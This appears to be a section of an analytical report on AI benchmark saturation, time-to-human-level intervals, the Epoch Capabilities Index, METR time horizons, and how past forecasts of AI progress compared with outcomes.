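| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | June 2016 | Crowd workers | January 2018 | 19 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | May 2019 | Crowd workers | January 2021 | 20 |
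| MMLU | September 2020 | Estimated experts | December 2023 | 39 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Experts | December 2024 | 13 |
| University of Tokyo entrance exam | 2024 (first attempt) | Best candidate | 2026 | About 24 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | April 2024 | People doing the same tasks | December 2025 or March 2026 | 20 or 23 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2024 (first judged attempt) | Gold medal | July 2025 | 12 |
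| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | August 2024 | None published | Unknown | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Average human attempt | By February 2026 | At most 11 |
| ClockBench | September 2025 | People reading the same clocks | Not by March 2026 | Over 6 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Paid professionals | Not by November 2026 | Over 13 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Typical successful first-time player | September 2026 | 6 |

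Sources disagree even on the older dates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) puts the time AI took to reach human level on SuperGLUE at under 18 months, and Contextual AI puts it at under a year. A model first scored above the human baseline after 20 months, but a Google model had come within a point of it after five, which may explain the shorter figures.

### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use an ordinary desktop computer. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a program then checks the computer's final state. The 369 tasks involve websites, files and office software. All run on the Ubuntu operating system with free programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP. Epoch AI notes that they therefore do not directly represent the Windows and Microsoft Office work that most people do.

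Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent tests, lists a human baseline of 72.36% and a score of 12.24% for the best early model. According to AIgazine, an agent that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6% in December 2025, one task above the human baseline. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0% for a single model, about ten tasks above the baseline.

GPT-5.4's score comes from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, had fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and tasks that no longer worked because websites had changed. The human baseline appears to come from the original tasks. People might do better on the repaired ones, which could erase GPT-5.4's small lead.

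OSWorld's harder successor has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* lists a summer 2026 run in which GPT-5.6 Sol earned 62.7% with partial credit but fully completed only 27.3% of the tasks. When AI reaches human level on this test will also depend on which score people use.

### SWE-bench Verified

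SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a real problem in it. The model must change the code to fix the problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

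OpenAI did not measure how many of the 500 problems a person could solve under the same conditions. Human developers originally fixed all of them, but they knew their projects and had no time limit. Without a proper baseline, nobody can say when AI reached human level. Stanford HAI places models below a human baseline and describes their 2025 performance as close to 100%, but its leaderboard chart shows a best score of 76.8%. Both figures can be right only if "close to 100%" means close to 100% of a human baseline of roughly 80%, and it is unclear where such a baseline would come from.

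The test also stopped being useful before anyone settled the question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One hidden test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

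Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9% by February 2026. A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original fix, and there is good evidence that some models did this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used the project's release notes to supply a detail missing from the problem description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

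### Is the interval shrinking?

In the table, the two ARC-AGI tests lasted at most 11 months, while ImageNet lasted almost six years. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks now last months, and very good ones a year or two. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports lifetimes of 7 to 21 months for several tests of robot manipulation. It counts a test as finished when the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks, so these lifetimes don't depend on how well people do.

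But the intervals do not shrink steadily. SQuAD, from 2016, lasted 19 months, slightly less than OSWorld, from 2024. Contextual AI found that progress was slightly slower on the newer tests in its 2023 chart, because AI had reached human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE so quickly that researchers responded with much harder tests.

How long a test lasts before AI reaches human level depends on the test's difficulty as well as on how fast AI improves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises test authors to aim for a starting score of 0.1% to 10% for the leading models, and considers a test that starts at 80% already obsolete. But Esposito and Zhang point out that a question every model fails is as useless for comparing models as one every model answers correctly. Many test authors therefore aim just beyond what current models can do, so when a test lasts only a short time, that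 is partly a result of its design.

Contextual AI's chart hides these differences in starting point. It converts each score to

(score − human baseline) / |starting score − human baseline|

so every test starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. On OSWorld, the distance from −1 to 0 is 60 percentage points. On GDPval, where the best model already won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with experts at release, it is only about 2.4 points if 50% counts as human level. The two lines would look equally long.

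The tests that people remember are also a biased sample. Few researchers keep reporting scores on a test that models solve at once, and leaving out such tests makes tests seem to last longer on average than they do. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks and found results from three or more dates for only 51%. Some of the rest were probably too easy, but others may have been too hard or unpopular.

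Unsolved tests have the opposite effect, and it is strongest for recent years. Suppose that AI progress never speeds up, and that each year's new tests always include equal numbers that last 6, 18 and 36 months. Someone who calculates the averages in December 2026 would find:

| Tests released in | Already passed | Average life of those passed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | All three groups | 20 months |
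| December 2024 | The 6- and 18-month tests | 12 months |
| December 2025 | The 6-month tests | 6 months |

The average falls by more than two thirds although nothing has changed. In the same way, ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, so its interval could be nine months at most by December.

The choice of human baseline can matter just as much:

| Test | Lower baseline | Months | Higher baseline | Months |
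|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Untrained raters | 0 | Estimated experts | 39 |
| GPQA | Skilled people from other fields | 0 | Experts, on the Diamond subset | 13 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Typical contestant | 0 | Full marks | 24 |

On MMLU, GPT-3 beat the untrained raters in the paper that introduced the test. The older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, according to Understanding AI, about two points below the raters. Smaller changes in the baseline matter less. Using the experts' 65% on the full GPQA set instead of 81.2% on the Diamond subset would probably move the date AI reached human level by only a few months, since Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 60% in September 2024.

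A fairer measure is the share of tests AI passed within a fixed time, counting unsolved tests too. AI passed none of the table's four pre-2020 tests within 13 months. Seven of the later tests have a human baseline and either at least 13 months of results or a pass within 13 months and enough time since release. AI passed three of these seven within 13 months: GPQA Diamond, the Mathematical Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that newer tests last less time, but 11 hand-picked tests are far too few to establish a trend.

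The content of the tests is a better argument that AI is improving faster. SQuAD tested whether models could find answers in a short passage, while GPQA uses questions that skilled people get wrong even with web access, yet GPQA lasted six months less. This argument is also limited, because what is hard for people may not be hard for models. ClockBench, which most adults would find easy, has lasted longer than a model took to go from failing ARC-AGI-2 to passing it, but only if models still cannot read clocks. The latest ClockBench result here is from March 2026.

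### The saturation index

Researchers often retire a test once it is saturated, whether or not the best models have reached human level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. The standard error is

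SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

where n is the number of questions. The usual formula divides by n itself. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost always appear unsaturated.

In early 2026 the first and fifth models on MMLU-Pro scored 91.16% and 88.6%, according to Stanford HAI. The test has about 12,000 questions, and the square root of 12,000 is about 110. This gives:

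- **Standard error:** √[(0.0806 + 0.1010) / 110], or about 0.041
- **R:** 0.0256 / 0.041, or about 0.63
- **S:** exp(−0.63²), or about 0.67

Akhtar and colleagues call a value from 0.3 up to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high. MMLU-Pro therefore falls just short of high saturation. The other rows below are their own examples:

| Test | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | R | S |
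|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

If the index used n instead of its square root, the standard error for MMLU-Pro would be 0.0039, R would be 6.6 and S would be practically zero. By ordinary statistics, the first model is clearly better than the fifth on these questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used n for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for declaring any one of them saturated.

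### What makes a test last

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those over five. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the factors together.

The other was size, and larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers S for the same gap. A larger test does measure small differences more precisely, but the finding is weak evidence that models improve more slowly on larger tests.

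Keeping the questions private did not seem to make benchmarks last much longer, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Privacy can also make scores more trustworthy without making a test last longer, since models may reach the top through skill. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, had lasted for years. This evidence is also limited, because the crowdsourced tests were older on average, which could explain some of the difference. Esposito and Zhang expect expert-written tests to become more expensive as models improve, since fewer people will be able to write questions that are hard enough.

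### Saturation without human level, and the reverse

A test can still rank AI systems after they pass the human baseline. In February 2026 the five highest scores on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 68.8% to 84.6%, all above the 62% success rate of human attempts.

Top models can also have similar scores while still below human level. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams, Stanford HAI's chart for the same month shows the top four models within about 1.5 points of each other, all just under the best human expert's 88.6%. LiveBench has the highest saturation in the table above, although its leading models scored only about 79%.

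Akhtar and colleagues call such a plateau stagnation if the models have not reached the highest score actually possible on the test. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, notes that stagnation can end. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, for example, rose slowly for years and then jumped above 75% in 2024. It is often hard to tell whether a plateau is temporary, because nobody knows exactly how many of the questions that models still get wrong are faulty.

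Scores near the real ceiling can be a sign of dependable skill. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 variants of the same questions, with changes such as rewording and stray characters. On an easy test of whether film reviews were positive, the models scored 95% to 97% and gave the same answer to all 24 variants for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random, that share would have been 33% to 54%. On harder tests, the answers changed much more often. The study covered only models that anyone can download and did not include deliberate attempts to mislead them.

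## Progress on a common scale, and how forecasts of it fared

No single test can show how much AI has improved since 2020, because early models fail the hard tests and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Researchers have tried combining many tests into one scale, and also measuring each task by how long it takes a person.

### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. They assumed that a model's expected score depends on the difference:

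score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Truong and colleagues used a similar formula to find faulty questions, but here a whole benchmark takes the place of one question. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve. It climbs slowly at first, quickly near 50%, where ability equals difficulty, and slowly again near 100%. The slope α sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

This method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, as an invented example, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy one, which puts its ability at 140, 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 27% on the hard one, which puts its ability at 150, 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore the more capable model despite its lower score. The method works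 only if other models took both tests, because their scores determine how far apart the two difficulties are.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula's weak point is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

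### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

The same gain in points raises scores more on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on this scale (145.4) but different slopes. A model that goes from 140 to 150 should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

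Epoch AI finds that the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Globaia's chart of the index also shows.

| Record holder | Date | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | – |
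| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 14.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 27 |

The apparent sharp acceleration in the last row covers only five months and rests on one record above the trend, which is too little to show that the trend has changed. Fable 5's score also has a 90% interval of 159 to 166, and old scores move when Epoch AI refits the whole scale to include new results. GPT-4's launch version, for example, is at 122 in Globaia's chart and 126 in Epoch AI's table.

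The evidence for an earlier speed-up is better. Epoch AI first estimated that progress went from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

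The fourth series, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, the fields that suit reinforcement learning best, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### People on the same scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to Ho and colleagues' scale. It treated each group of people as if it were another model and took the group's scores from published studies. (These figures use the paper's original units, each worth about 24 points of the Epoch index.)

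| Group | Ability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Close in 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The lab gives a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last row. That range is far too narrow, because most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores. "Top performer" is based on two, the top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, and a mathematical olympiad gold medalist's 90% on a sample of MATH problems. Models passed 90% on MATH in 2024, so the projected date probably depends mostly on the one GeoBench score.

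The date also depends on the assumed rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain 0.55 units a year. At that rate, models would take just over three years to go from 2.81, where the lab places GPT-5, to 4.53, and would get there in late 2028.

A deeper problem is that different things are hard for people and for models. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human scored above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests of common sense and simple puzzles, which are hard for models, while experts had mostly taken science exams. To restore the expected order, the lab removed eight benchmarks, including many of the tests on which people do best.

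The lab has since tried measuring four separate abilities instead of one. On scientific knowledge, models are already above every human group. On abstract puzzles, the trend reaches the level of domain experts in spring 2027 and of top performers in mid-2028. On long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, the trend passes a committee of experts in mid-2027. But only 6% of the possible scores exist. Four of the ten runs of the statistical program also placed the human groups differently, which moves these dates by months or years.

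### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. Its researchers had skilled people do a range of software and research tasks, and timed them. They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner.

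| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one work week |

These figures come from tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

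The long-run trend since 2019 is a doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates are faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for late 2026. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
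|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,024 times |

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot easily check its work. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Margondai and colleagues put the 50% horizon at usually about four times the 80% horizon. If either ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours.

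### How far to trust the horizons

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so by early 2026 they were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes. The model's estimated horizon of 12 hours therefore had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR used estimates of how long people would take, because nobody had timed a person doing them.

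The human times are uncertain too, because METR averaged only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to account for this and other uncertainties. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that affects all the tasks alike moves every model's horizon by the same factor. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers, which would make the trend itself wrong.

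Doubling an AI model's time horizon takes more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Doublings above 30 minutes require more similar amounts of improvement, so the trend since 2025 is easier to interpret than the earlier trend.

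The tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers, and the results do not carry over well to work that needs judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the open-ended results: models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

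*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated models' METR horizons at 80% success from their index scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting scores to horizons, or from the companies measuring task length differently. But the gap is much larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found in METR's data. It suggests a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks cannot yet take over a typical week of a researcher's work.

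### What caused the progress

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and better algorithms add to the effect by letting developers reach the same level with less of it. In 2024, Ho and other researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined, the growth in compute and the better algorithms are equivalent to a 14-fold yearly increase in compute. If progress depends on the logarithm of this combined figure, compute accounts for about 60% of progress and algorithms for about 40%.

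Ho and colleagues (2025) found faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies had, which would raise the share of progress that comes from algorithms. That share can't be cleanly separated from the share that comes from compute, because developers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, and some improvements only help large models.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of reasoning training. Subtracting the 6 points a year of ordinary models from the 14 of reasoning models gives a crude estimate of that effect: 8 points a year, more than half of recent progress on the index. However, companies started using much more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they let models spend more compute on each answer, so Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

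Some of this speed may be temporary. Companies at first used only a small part of their compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part many times over without increasing their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this argument, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest doubling time does not yet show a slowdown.

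AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of the index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

### Past forecasts and what happened

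In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on the MATH competition problems to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. Progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which tested recognition of images altered to fool the system.

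| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score in June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Score on altered images in June 2022 | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, experts | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Matching the best Putnam contestants, AI researchers | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
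| Folding laundry as well as a shop worker, AI researchers | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by then |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | August 2025 | About 75% |
| 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by the fall |

The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute later checked the forecasts for four of the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts had given them 24.6%. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not help much with AI, whose recent history pointed to faster change than most people found believable.

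AI researchers have forecast some milestones too late and others too early. In the 2016 survey, they expected robots to fold laundry about 28 years before machines matched the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition, but the mathematics came first, or at least there is much better evidence for it. Robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a Stanford HAI figure that Margondai and colleagues cite.

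Researchers' longer-range forecasts are also unstable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A 2022 survey had put that date at 2060.

After 2023 some forecasters expected progress to accelerate, and for a while they were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the actual score was about 75%. The gap is partly due to faulty problems in the benchmark, which probably made 85% impossible to reach legitimately. ryan_greenblatt had also seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was just over two hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

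Cotra's first forecast for 2026 was too low, and the second so far looks too high. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's fall result for GPT-6 Astra, about one work week, is near January's 80th percentile and well below the March forecast, though newer models may do better.

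Simple extrapolation did no better. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about 8 hours for September 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 22 hours. Both are well below the roughly 40 hours METR found, although part of the difference may come from the new tasks.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues projected an ability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 190 on the Epoch index. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six months ahead of that trend. If the index instead rises by 14 points a year from 174, it will reach about 200 by October 2028.

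They also converted the projection into a time horizon, based on a close relationship between ability and METR's results up to 2025, and got 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4. That is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so the 17 weeks probably count nights and weekends. Extending METR's trend directly from 40 hours in September 2026 gives a much wider spread:

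| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2028 | Horizon in September 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 working weeks | 2.3 working years |
| 4 months | 1.3 working years | 82 working years |
| 3.6 months | 2 working years | Over 200 working years |

The largest numbers on this scale have little meaning. Cotra argues that almost no task takes a year the way fixing a small bug takes an hour, because large projects consist of parts that different people can work on at the same time. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work well, a team of them might make progress on a project of any size. But dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take a person two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a team of people would need.

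All of these projections assume that the causes of past progress continue. In a report on AI in 2030 that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data, and judged that companies could probably overcome each of the likely bottlenecks. Whether they can depends on money. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a $500 million run today would be followed in four years by one costing about $75 billion. Companies will pay that only if they expect AI to earn much more than it does now.

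Electricity supply may slow the growth of training compute before money does. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power as one of the tightest limits. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. Reaching it would require growth of about 3.3 times a year from 2025 to 2030, which is slower than the growth since 2020. By late 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, no known run had used more compute, although companies now disclose less about their training.

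Under the Chinchilla rule, 400 times the compute would require about 20 times as much training text, and people may not have written that much. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text, and developers can generate large numbers of checkable problems for it in mathematics and programming. They have no comparable supply of problems for choosing a research direction or judging an argument, the kinds of work on which METR found models weakest.
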